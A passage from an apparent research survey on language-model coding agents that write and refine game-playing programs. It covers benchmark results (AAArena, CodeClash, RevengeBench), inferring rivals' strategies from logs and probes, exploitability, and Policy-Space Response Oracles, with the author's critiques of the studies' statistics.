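| Dorado | 323 | 4,241 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 156 |
| Miracle | 253 | 4,391 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
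| LOTA | 200 | 4,513 | 15 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 74 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 6,368 | 5 | 34 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, and no model did in the other six. Of those, the models came closest in Dorado, where three of them placed second. In LOTA, a game in which heroes fight along fixed lanes, the models' best program came 15th.

Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other six models in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3, which won four games each, may therefore be partly due to the difference in tools. The six models in Codex are easier to compare with one another, although Codex may suit OpenAI's model best.

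Yang and colleagues stress that agents did worse in games with longer rules. In five of the six games with the shortest rules, at least one model came first, compared with only one of the six with the longest. They see this as a sign that agents struggle to turn complex rules into good strategies. The size of the pool explains the pattern at least as well. All six games that a model won have pools of 170 programs or fewer, and five of the other six have at least 191. A bigger pool probably contains a stronger best program, whatever the rules. With only 12 games, the two explanations are hard to separate.

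### From 41st to second in Dorado

GLM-5.3's run in Dorado shows where the improvement came from. In this game, two players each control a base and recruit heroes, who mine gold, fight and can become stronger for a price. A player wins by destroying the other's base. If both bases survive to the turn limit, the player with more wealth in gold and heroes wins. GLM-5.3 started at rank 41. The table lists the full evaluations at which it set a new best.

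| Evaluation | Rating | Rank | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1782 | 36 | Keep mining, and attack the enemy base only when it is weak |
| 4 | 1801 | 35 | Send every living hero to meet a serious threat |
| 6 | 1803 | 35 | Also do so after recent damage to the base |
| 8 | 1863 | 29 | Stop counting dead miners as occupying a mine, and spread the living ones out |
| 9 | 1978 | 18 | Penalise sending two miners to one mine more heavily |
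| 10 | 2040 | 14 | Track when each mine is open |
| 11 | 2188 | 3 | Spend upgrades on two core heroes while protecting mining income |
| 16 | 2210 | 2 | Counterattack with one hero, but only after sustained aggression |

The mining edits worked because the rules set a mine's output by its best miner, so a second hero at the same mine adds nothing. At evaluation 9, the edit that Yang and colleagues highlight changed one number, raising the penalty for sharing a mine from 2,000 to 5,000, and the program rose 11 places.

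Between evaluations 2 and 16, GLM-5.3's rating rose by 428 points. The mining and upgrade edits account for 385 of them, and the three edits about responding to an enemy's attacks account for about 43. This split is approximate because each version may contain other changes. But it suggests that GLM-5.3 improved mainly by learning how the game works, which would have helped against almost any opponent.

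Some changes lowered the agent's rank. A version with four heroes fell to 46th, and one that used an ability called Sacrifice unconditionally fell to 43rd. Each time, the agent restored its best program before trying something else.

The finished programs were fairly simple. Yang and colleagues classified the decision code of the best program from every model in every game, 84 programs in all. On average, 79% of the code was hand-written rules and formulas for scoring possible moves, and 13% searched for paths and territory. Three more elaborate kinds of code made up the remaining 8%. One of these, which covers guessing hidden information, modelling the opponent and choosing at random, was common only in AquaWar, where players hide the identities of their fish. It made up 30% of the code in that game.

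### Which feedback helps

Yang and colleagues also varied the feedback that GLM-5.3 received in Pacman, AntWar and Miracle. They first compared four ways to choose opponents for the test matches. The agent could pick them itself, climb from the program ranked 30th towards the top, face random opponents or face only the best four. The agent's own choices gave better results than random ones in all three games. Climbing gave the best results in Pacman and AntWar but did worse than random choice in Miracle.

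Playing only the best four opponents came last in all three games. If the four methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of the same one finishing last every time. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated mismatches give the agent little it can act on. This is plausible, since a program that always loses will still lose after a small improvement.

Smaller differences in these experiments may be due to chance. Another experiment varied how many opponents the agent tested at once, and two or four worked best. Both this experiment and the one on choosing opponents include a condition described as letting the agent pick its own opponents, four at a time, and see detailed replays. In Pacman, this set-up was rated 2097 in one experiment and 2704 in the other. The agent's own choices and the climb differed by only 31 points in Pacman, so it's unclear which was better there.

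The evidence that detailed replays help is stronger. When the agent learned only whether it had won each test match, it placed 11th instead of first in Pacman, 22nd instead of ninth in AntWar, and 23rd instead of 15th in Miracle. The difference in Miracle could be due to chance, because GLM-5.3 placed only 26th in that game in the main comparison, which included detailed replays.

More feedback of the same kind helped less. Yang and colleagues continued four of GLM-5.3's weaker runs until each had used three times the original budget. The best program stayed in 17th place in Generals and 22nd in LOTA. It rose from ninth to sixth in AntWar2 and from 26th to 19th in Miracle. Other Miracle runs reached 15th and 16th place on the original budget, so starting again might have been a better use of the extra matches.

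Finally, the agent studied matches between other players instead of its own, while still receiving 16 full evaluations of its program. It came first in Pacman and 19th in AntWar, where it had come fifth using its own matches. In Miracle, it came 15th, up from 26th in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that other players' experience can help an agent get past a plateau, but GLM-5.3 also reached 15th using its own matches in the replay experiment. Studying other players' matches is clearly enough to improve a program, but these results don't show that it works better than studying one's own.

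### CodeClash's ladder of human programs

In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues tested 2025 models against human programs in a harsher format. They collected 58 programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and ranked them by playing every pair against each other. A model starts with the weakest program's code and plays seven rounds against one opponent at a time, revising its code between rounds. To advance, it has to win the last round and, according to the main text, a majority of the seven, though the formula in the appendix requires only three.

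The climb ends at the first failure. An agent that has ruined its program by the seventh round cannot continue, whereas in AAArena its earlier version would still count. Most climbs ended because the model lost the last round, not because it won too few rounds overall.

The table gives each model's best score from five attempts, next to its rating in the CodeClash tournaments.

| Model | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble tournament rating | Core War tournament rating |
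|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 57 | 260 | 1092 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 | 1044 | 1043 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 201 | 1293 | 1199 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 | 1423 | 1641 |

According to the appendix, the ranks count up from the weakest program, and a model's score is the rank of the strongest opponent it beat, so higher is better. By that account, GPT-5 Mini stopped one place short of the top in RobotRumble and climbed higher than any other model on the Core War ladder. The Core War result would be remarkable, because GPT-5 Mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models in the tournaments.

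Yang and colleagues don't remark on this reversal. They describe the ladder results as broadly consistent with the tournaments, and the gap to human experts as substantial. Both descriptions would make more sense if the ranks were numbered from the strongest program down, which would put GPT-5 Mini near the bottom of both ladders. The appendix explicitly gives the opposite order, so the reading that places GPT-5 Mini higher has better support. Still, the conflict makes these scores weak evidence that the models that do best against fixed opponents differ from those that do best against opponents that revise their programs.

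In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model in the tournaments, didn't win a single round against a program written by a human expert. The six first places that agents took in AAArena suggest that they have since improved a great deal, although the games and scoring differ.

CodeClash also tested whether an agent's tools affect its score by giving three models a larger set of tools, including a file viewer and a code search. No score on either ladder changed by more than two places. But the models rarely used the extra navigation tools, so the test doesn't show how much Claude Code and Codex affect results in AAArena.

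### The training opponent decides the lesson

An agent in AAArena tunes its program against the same opponents that decide its rank, so the results can't show how well the program would do against unfamiliar ones. In *TEXTCRAFT*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained players against one set of opponents and tested them against another. The players are language models that give text orders to their units throughout a strategy game, rather than writing programs. Only a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice changes between games. A stronger model writes it after reading records of the player's games.

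The game has three basic kinds of fighter. Marauders have the advantage over soldiers, soldiers over strikers, and strikers over marauders. Artiles and colleagues trained two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, against each of four simple scripted bots or against all four in turn. They froze the handbooks after 12 and 24 training games and tested each one in 80 games against eight language models without handbooks. The table gives the number of wins.

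| Training opponent | Luna, after 12 | Luna, after 24 | Haiku, after 12 | Haiku, after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive bot | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| All four bots | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Rush bot | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| Economy bot | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random bot | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

The Defensive bot builds only soldiers, so Luna's handbook recommended marauders. That advice also worked well against the language models, because they had similar habits. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, opened with soldiers in almost every game and kept making them. The Economy bot builds only marauders, so Luna learned to build strikers. Luna lost its first four training games against this bot and won the next 20, but it won only 23 of its 80 test games, so its winning streak in training did not predict how the counter would perform elsewhere.

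A different problem is that fixed opponents stop exposing an agent's mistakes once it beats them all. Against the Rush bot, Luna won every training game from the second set of four on, so the handbook's author saw no defeats that could reveal bad advice. Between 12 and 24 games, the recommended limit on workers drifted from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24, and marauders fell from 66% of the army to 37%. Luna's test wins dropped from 63 to 44.

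Training against all four bots taught Luna to scout first and then choose an army, but this approach won fewer test games than the fixed marauder plan. The exact ranking of the training conditions is uncertain, because each had only one training run per model and Haiku did almost as well after training against the Economy bot as against the Defensive one.

Artiles and colleagues also had the same teacher write a handbook from the rules alone. Haiku won none of its ten games against Sonnet 5 with this handbook, but won 35 of 70 with seven handbooks based on training games. All seven recommended an early barracks (the building that trains fighters) and an army of marauders, while the rules-only handbook gave less definite advice, such as to expand "only when rich and secure". Artiles and colleagues think weaker models do better with a specific plan than with broad advice. But the two kinds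 of handbook differ both in whether they draw on training games and in how firmly they commit to a plan, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

These plans worked less well against an opponent that responded during the match. With handbooks from all four bots, Haiku never beat Claude Opus 5 in 80 games, and Luna won only twice. Haiku began with the usual marauder opening but had no effective response once Opus broke up the attack. Luna did better with its handbook from the Defensive bot, winning three of ten games against Opus.

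### Do programs carry over to stronger opponents?

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, asked a similar question about programs. Coding agents developed full programs for the strategy games StarCraft II and Civilization by playing against the games' built-in opponents at a chosen difficulty. The agents had no budget or deadline. Huang and Xiao then tested the finished programs in 16 games with new random seeds and, in StarCraft II, new maps.

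Newer models have written programs that beat opponents older models' programs never beat. At StarCraft II's Elite level, Claude Opus 4.8's programs won no games and Claude Fable 5's won 59% on average, while GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games. At the highest level, where the built-in opponent cheats, Fable 5's programs won no games and Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12.

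Programs did much better when moved to easier opponents than to harder ones. Astra's best program developed at the highest level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, while its programs developed at the Elite level won at most one game in six at the Insane level. In Civilization, the programs Astra developed against a single opponent of normal strength won all 48 test games, but only 74% of the decided games in seven other settings. Adding a second opponent reduced their success the most.

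Repeatedly testing a program on the same cases can also limit how much it improves. Huang and Xiao studied this in a single-player dungeon game, where each random seed creates a different challenge. They paused an agent partway through its work and continued from that point twice, once with the test seeds it had been using and once with new ones. When Fable 5 continued with new seeds, its final programs succeeded 12.4 percentage points more often on average. Nine of its twelve pairs finished, and the program developed with new seeds did better in all nine. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear gain. Most of the Opus 5 programs were already near a perfect score, and Sonnet 5 made little use of the tests.

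An agent in AAArena can run 16 evaluations against the same pool of opponents, so its rank may overstate how well its program would do against new ones. Core War programs evolved against fixed opponents can overfit to them in the same way. Hiding a fifth of each pool until the end would show how large the effect is.

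## Inferring a rival's hidden strategy

An agent facing an unfamiliar program usually has only match logs, which show the rival's moves but not the rule behind them. Opponent modelling means working out that rule. A coding agent can write its opponent model as a program that takes the game position the rival faces and predicts its move. For example, if the agent suspects that a rival snake always heads for the nearest food, it can code that rule in a few lines, run it on the last round's positions and count the wrong predictions.

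A model that fits the log of a rival's past moves may still fail to predict new ones. For example, a table of every logged position and the rival's move there describes past play perfectly, but it can't predict the move in a position it doesn't contain. A rule such as "head for the nearest food" can also be applied to new positions. Even with accurate predictions, the agent must still find a reply that takes advantage of them and program it correctly.

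### Rebuilding hidden programs

*RevengeBench* (June 2026) first tests prediction, then whether prediction helps an agent win. The researchers started with almost 15,000 program files that language models had written for CodeClash. They removed broken programs and near-copies, kept 40 per arena, and hid the 15 highest-rated in each of five arenas. They left out Core War because they could not measure how far apart two programs' actions were. The 75 hidden targets range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

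The agent has to write a program that makes the same moves as the target. It gets five rounds of up to 30 steps. In each round it receives logs of the target playing 20 opponents, and a list of the positions in which its current copy chose a different move from the target. It can also write up to five probes, which are opponents designed to draw out informative behaviour. To see how the target moves in a particular position, the agent has to write an opponent whose play leads there, because it can't set up the position directly.

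The definition of a wrong move depends on the game. In BattleSnake, a direction is either right or wrong. In poker, folding when the target bets counts as a complete error, but betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small one. The average error over all turns is the distance D, which runs from 0 to 1. Write D_0 for the distance of the simple program that every agent starts from, and D_min for the lowest distance the agent reaches in any round. The score is

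1 − D_min / D_0

If the starting program has a distance of 0.50 and the best copy has 0.14, the score is 1 − 0.14/0.50 = 0.72, so the agent has closed 72% of the gap. GPT-5 also averaged 72% over the 75 targets, the best result among the twelve models in the main comparison. GPT-oss-120b came last with 34%. GPT-5.5 reached 83% in Codex with high reasoning effort, and the change of tools and the extra reasoning contributed about equally to its improvement. All of these models are older than the strongest ones in AAArena, so current agents can probably do better.

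The score is generous in that it uses the best round, even when the agent's final copy was worse than an earlier one. This happened for 16% to 55% of the targets, depending on the model.

It also provides little information about RoboCode. As a baseline, the researchers drew five other programs at random from the same arena and took whichever was closest to the target. This baseline's average distance in RoboCode was 0.10. GPT-5 did slightly better at 0.08, but the three other models in the same table did worse, with distances between 0.16 and 0.19. In the other four arenas, most copies were much closer to the target than the baseline was.

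### Finding a snake's rules

GPT-5's work on one BattleSnake program shows how an agent gets from moves to rules. It began with the positions in which its copy and the target disagreed. Then it wrote a probe, a snake that picked its moves from a fixed list of priorities, to bring out the target's consistent preferences. The target seemed to chase food, but in one position it went up although the food-chasing rule called for left. GPT-5 looked at the full board, and then at a position in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to food. It settled on three rules, applied in this order:

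1. Rule out unsafe moves.
2. Of the moves that remain, choose the one that ends closest to the nearest food, counting squares across plus squares up or down.
3. If two moves tie, move vertically.

Suppose the nearest food is three squares to the left and two squares up. Moving left or up shortens the distance from five to four, so the third rule breaks the tie and the snake moves up. If another snake blocks that square, the first rule excludes the move and the snake goes left. An agent could not infer the third rule from a log in which the food was always straight ahead, because the snake would make the same moves with any tie-break.

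### Watching and probing

The researchers ran four of the models again without probes to see how much probing helped. They also tried two other methods. In one, the agent saw only another model's written summaries of the target's behaviour. In the other, the agent wrote five independent drafts from one round of logs, and only the best-fitting one counted. The table gives the average distance from the target, so lower is better.

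| Model | Logs only | Logs and probes | Summaries only | Best of five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 (without poker) | no valid code |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 (without poker) | no valid code |

Probing clearly helped only DeepSeek v4 Pro, and some of that gain may come from one bad run without probes. In poker, its average distance was 0.12 without probes and 0.05 with them. The 15 results without probes varied widely, and a single program at the maximum distance of 1, with the rest near 0.06, would explain both the average and the spread.

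The researchers think that probes help models that can design good ones. GPT-5's probe was a snake that avoided walls and survived a long time, so that the target would pass through many different positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. The researchers' explanation fits the failures they saw, but GPT-5 gained only 0.01 from probing. When the target plays 20 varied opponents every round, the logs may already contain most of what a probe would show.

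Summaries beat logs in Halite for all four models, although they did worse in most other cases. A Halite program gives orders to many map squares at once, and a short description may be easier to use than thousands of orders. The Halite results are also noisy. When the researchers repeated the test five times with Gemma 4 31B, the targets that were hard to copy in one run were often easy in the next. Results also varied this way in RobotRumble and, to a lesser degree, RoboCode. Only BattleSnake and poker gave stable results.

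### From a copy to a win

A copy of a rival's code may still be accurate enough to help an agent beat that rival, even with a few errors. The follow-up test compared agents playing a fixed target under three conditions: with its true code, with a recovered copy of that code, or with no information about the target. Five models each faced 20 targets, five from every arena except poker. The researchers give two different totals for the number of tournaments, but both accounts describe the same three conditions and about 81,000 simulated games.

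All five models won least often with no information, more often with the imperfect recovered code and most often with the true code. But the researchers used only the five best-recovered targets in each arena, so a typical copy would probably help less.

Weaker models gained the most from seeing a rival's code. GPT-5 already won often without any information, and its early advantage from the code shrank towards zero as it learned from its results. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved little on their own, and the code still helped them in the fifth round.

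The researchers also support this finding with a correlation, which is much weaker evidence. For each model, they correlated its win rate against each target without the code with its gain from seeing the code. The correlations were negative, meaning that each model tended to gain more against targets it had struggled to beat. But the gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so an unlucky run without the code lowers the initial win rate and raises the gain. This would produce a negative correlation even if the code were useless.

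### Reading code and using it

CodeClash is a different test, in which the rival keeps revising its code. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a read-only copy of the program its opponent had used in the previous round. They ran ten tournaments for each pairing of three models.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
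| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The main text gives the arena as Core War, but the appendix gives it as Halite. The results fit Halite much better. With hidden code, GPT-5 won 66.8% of its rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.0%. In the main tournaments, GPT-5 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Halite but far behind it in Core War.

Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection doesn't necessarily bring an advantage. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment can't show that reading the code was useless. GPT-5 may have looked when it mattered most, and it was already the strongest of the three. Both sides could also see each other's code, so the benefits could have cancelled out. The changes are also small. Each model played 20 tournaments, and one agent often wins nearly every round of a tournament, so 7.8 points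 is equivalent to a different agent winning fewer than two tournaments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read its rival's program almost every round and won no more often than before, which shows that lack of access was not its problem. To benefit, an agent has to find a weakness in the code and write a reply that exploits it before the rival fixes it. In *RevengeBench* the target didn't change, so there was no risk of the weakness being fixed first.

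### Playing better without predicting better

An agent can also improve its results without understanding its opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a hide-and-seek game with the same structure as matching pennies. The seeker plays Even, gaining a point for a match and losing one otherwise, and the hider plays Odd. The language models chose every move themselves, but most of their opponents were programs, so the researchers could look up the exact probability of the opponent's next move and, for some opponents, its prediction of the model's move.

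Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of earlier games labelled with good moves. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. A second version of the training also improved its play. On a few recorded games, the model trained this way predicted the opponent with a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before training but still worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering "50%".

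The model played better, although its predictions remained worse than a constant guess. A player that chooses at random averages zero against any opponent, so a score of −13.5 means that the opponent was predicting the model. The model could have recovered almost all of that loss just by becoming harder to predict. Luck could account for the remaining 2.3 points over 20 matches.

Payoff is also a crude measure of prediction accuracy in this game. If the opponent will choose left with probability 0.55, a seeker that estimates 0.95 goes left and earns the same as a seeker that estimates 0.55.

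Xie and colleagues then tested inferring information separately from using it. GPT-5.4 faced 54 decisions from recorded matches and first estimated what the opponent expected it to do. It chose the best action in 36 of them (66.7%). When the researchers replaced its estimate with the opponent's true expectation, it chose the best action in 52 (96.3%). In another set of matches, GPT-5.4's own estimates of that expectation were less accurate than making the same guess every time.

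A hider that expects the seeker on the left will tend to go right, so its true expectation reveals most of the answer. GPT-5.4 could reliably take that step, but it had difficulty working out the expectation from the history of moves. Its internal activity may have contained more information than its answers did. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers read opponents' strategies from models' internal activity more accurately than the models stated them.

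### Weighing several explanations

An agent in *RevengeBench* has to hand in one program, even if several fit the log. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, kept many candidates at once. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes a set of short programs that might explain the observed behaviour. Each program λ then gets a weight according to how well it predicted the actions a in the history h:

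p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × p(a₁ | λ) × p(a₂ | λ) × … × p(a_n | λ)

The first factor on the right, p(λ), favours shorter programs. The others allow for noise. Each equals 1 − ε if the program predicts the action correctly, and ε divided by the number of other possible actions if it doesn't. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most likely programs and takes a weighted vote of their predictions.

With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If program A predicts all ten actions correctly and program B, which is the same length, predicts eight, A is (0.9/0.02)² = 2,025 times as likely as B. If both predict all ten, their likelihoods are equal, and only a difference in length can make their weights differ.

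Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on scripted characters in a grid world, on people playing in the same world, and on simulated household robots. It predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. Its programs also worked on new maps, with some loss of accuracy, and predicted behaviour there better than the alternative methods did. People were better than ROTE at anticipating behaviour with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

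None of these characters was trying to beat anyone. The "best of five drafts" method in *RevengeBench* applies a version of the idea to competitive programs, and it did worse than steady revision. But it is a weak test of ROTE, because it used only five candidates and one round of logs, and it submitted the best candidate instead of letting several vote.

### Different programs, same moves

An agent cannot always determine which program a rival is using by collecting more logs, because two programs can differ in their code and still make the same move in every position that has come up so far. A strategy is identifiable from a set of observations if no other strategy would have produced them.

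The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives simple examples. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played 30-round games against fixed strategies and saw only the last ten rounds. One strategy always cooperates and another always defects. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects from then on. The table shows what each strategy's recent moves look like.

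| Rival's strategy | If the player has always cooperated | If the player has kept defecting | Its reply after the defecting player cooperates once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Tit for tat | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Grim trigger | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Always defect | defects | defects | defects |

A player's own moves limit what it can learn about a rival's strategy. Three of the strategies look the same to a player that always cooperates, and a different three look the same to one that keeps defecting. As mutual defections filled the log, the model increasingly misidentified tit for tat as a strategy that always defects. It kept defecting, which produced more of the same evidence. In almost 95% of the rounds against tit for tat that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its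 reasoning and then dropped it.

Cooperating once would have tested the belief at a loss of one point, since with the usual payoffs, cooperating against a defector earns 0 instead of 1. If the rival turns out to be playing tit for tat, the two can then earn 3 points each per round instead of 1.

Some tests can lose a player far more points. Suppose a rival has always cooperated and 20 rounds remain. If the rival cooperates unconditionally, defecting in every round earns 100 points. If it uses grim trigger, defecting in every round earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 19, for a total of 24, while steady cooperation would have earned 60. The player can't find out which rival it faces without risking that loss. Probes in *RevengeBench* don't lose the player any points because they take place outside any match that counts.

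Failing to identify a rival's strategy sometimes does no harm. Against an opponent that chose at random, the model named the right strategy only 26% of the time but put an average probability of 87% on the best move. Always defecting is the best reply to random play, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. Grim trigger, once triggered, behaves exactly like a strategy that always defects, so a player then has no reason to tell the two apart.

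A close fit also doesn't prove that a model works the same way as the player it describes. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. For each kind of player, they found many programs of different complexity that fitted about equally well. They picked the simplest of these and treated it as a hypothesis about how the player chooses.

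### Rivals that randomise, change or hide

The targets in *RevengeBench* did not adapt and were not written to resist analysis. An author who expects a rival program to be observed can make its strategy harder to infer in several ways.

One way for a program to hide its strategy is to randomise. If it shows heads 60% of the time, an observer needs about 100 moves to distinguish the habit clearly from chance. At 51%, the observer needs about 10,000, and at exactly 50% there is no habit to find.

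Randomising also distorts how *RevengeBench* scores copies. Suppose a target shows heads with probability 0.7. An exact copy that makes its own random draws will differ from the target in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of moves, while a program that always shows heads will differ in only 30%. Counting mismatched moves would therefore rank the always-heads program above the exact copy. Comparing predicted probabilities with the true ones, as Xie and colleagues do, avoids this.

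A rival can also change its style. Suppose it shows heads 50 times and then tails 50 times. An observer that pools all 100 moves sees an even split and concludes that the rival is random, although almost every move was predictable. An observer that looks only at the last ten moves notices the change quickly but will often mistake a chance streak for a habit. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) compromises by prompting the model to give priority to the latest consistent behaviour if it detects a shift, while still considering earlier rounds. This helps only if the new style lasts long enough to recognise. In CodeClash the rival can submit a new program every round, so even a perfect copy of the last one may be out of date.

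Wang and colleagues found that the players they studied had more difficulty against rivals that adapt during a match. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 beat bots with fixed patterns more often than people did, but they generally did less well against bots that looked for patterns in the player's own moves. The programs that best described the models' play tracked the opponent's habits but did not account for the opponent doing the same.

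A program can hide part of its strategy. It might contain a routine that runs only after turn 200, or only when the opponent makes a particular opening move. Until then, it plays exactly as it would without the routine, so no analysis of its earlier moves can detect it. Probes could reveal the routine, but only if the observer thinks of the right trigger. The routine would be easier to find if the observer could read the code, although authors can try to mislead readers there too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner classified programs by how they responded to a rival's code, and one of their categories was the feint, a program written mainly to mislead, for example with comments that don't match what it does.

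## Best responses and equilibrium between written programs

A program written to beat one rival can easily lose to another. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how often this happens in two-player Texas Hold'em. They observed seven poker programs, typically for five million hands each, and estimated how often each one folded, called or raised in different situations. From each estimate they computed an approximate best response. They then played the seven responses against all seven programs and an eighth that plays close to equilibrium.

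Every response beat the program it was meant for, but the responses lost 42 of the 49 other match-ups. The response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 a hand to each of the seven other opponents. (A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand.) The near-equilibrium program didn't lose to any of the others, but it won only 93 millibets a hand from A60.

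Even a small change in the rival can matter. The programs S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1239 beat S1239 by 106 millibets a hand, while the response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75, about 30% less.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy can lose to an opponent that knows it and replies as well as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff v, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of a strategy s is how far its payoff can fall below that value:

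exploitability(s) = v − min over r of u(s, r)

Here r ranges over every strategy open to the opponent. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

In matching pennies, suppose Odd shows heads 60% of the time and Even shows heads with a probability p above one half. Even wins an average of 0.2 × (2p − 1) pennies per round. If Odd switches to always showing tails, Even loses an average of 2p − 1 pennies per round. Even therefore risks losing five pennies to an opponent that notices its bias toward heads for each penny it expects to win from Odd's bias.

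For poker, Johanson and colleagues computed a reply to an imaginary opponent that follows the real opponent's observed habits with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to those habits. They proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the observed habits. In their experiments, giving up a small part of the winnings greatly reduced exploitability.

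*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Against one opponent, setting p to one half achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Playing the best response in 6% of hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest would also limit the risk, but would achieve only about 6% of the gain.

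Li and Huang's algorithm also checks each strategy before playing it. It computes the strategy's exploitability, which is the most that any opponent could win from it, and rejects the strategy if that exceeds a budget. If the opponent model is wrong, the player may win less, but its expected loss stays within the budget. With the same opponent model, a fixed mixture of equilibrium and best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.15 for the checked strategies. The check works only because Leduc hold'em is small enough for a computer to go through every possible hand.

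Programs can easily call a random-number generator, which is one advantage they have over language models that choose moves themselves. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. An opponent fitted to a model's choices gained 16% to 56% of its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomizer, the gain fell below 14% for all six, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna it was indistinguishable from zero.

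### Policy-Space Response Oracles

An author who doesn't know the next rival can prepare for a mixture of possible ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method for this, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is another word for a strategy, and an oracle is any procedure that looks for a best response. When both sides choose from the same set of programs, the method works as follows:

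1. Play all the programs in the pool against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each side picks a program, and compute an equilibrium mixture. Write σ_j for the probability of program π_j.
3. Search for a new program π with the highest average payoff against that mixture, σ_1 × u(π, π_1) + … + σ_K × u(π, π_K).
4. Add the new program to the pool and start again.

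In a zero-sum game where both sides have the same options, the equilibrium mixture averages zero against itself. If the search finds a program that averages more than zero against the mixture, the mixture is exploitable. If no such program exists, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, which includes programs nobody has written.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the steps. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. The pool starts with one program that always plays rock.

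| Iteration | Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | +1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | +1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any | 0 |

In the second iteration, the pool contains only rock and paper, and the mixture drops rock because paper beats rock and ties with itself. The new mixture is as exploitable as the old one, because scissors always beats paper. Exploitability falls from 1 to 0 only when scissors joins the pool.

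To see why the process stops there, write r, p and s for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in the mixture. The average payoffs against it are

- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and some reply gains. They are all zero only when r = p = s, which means each probability is one third. A reply that mixes the three moves then also gets zero, because its payoff is an average of theirs.

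An agent that replied only to the newest program would never reach this mixture. It would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, cycling like the two agents in matching pennies. Lanctot and colleagues treat this simpler method, iterated best response, as a special case of PSRO that puts all the probability on the latest program. According to *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023), researchers had already used it to write game-playing programs, searching through small changes to the code. A single opponent gave this search little guidance, because a small change to a losing program usually produces another losing program. *Digital Red Queen* also skips the equilibrium step.

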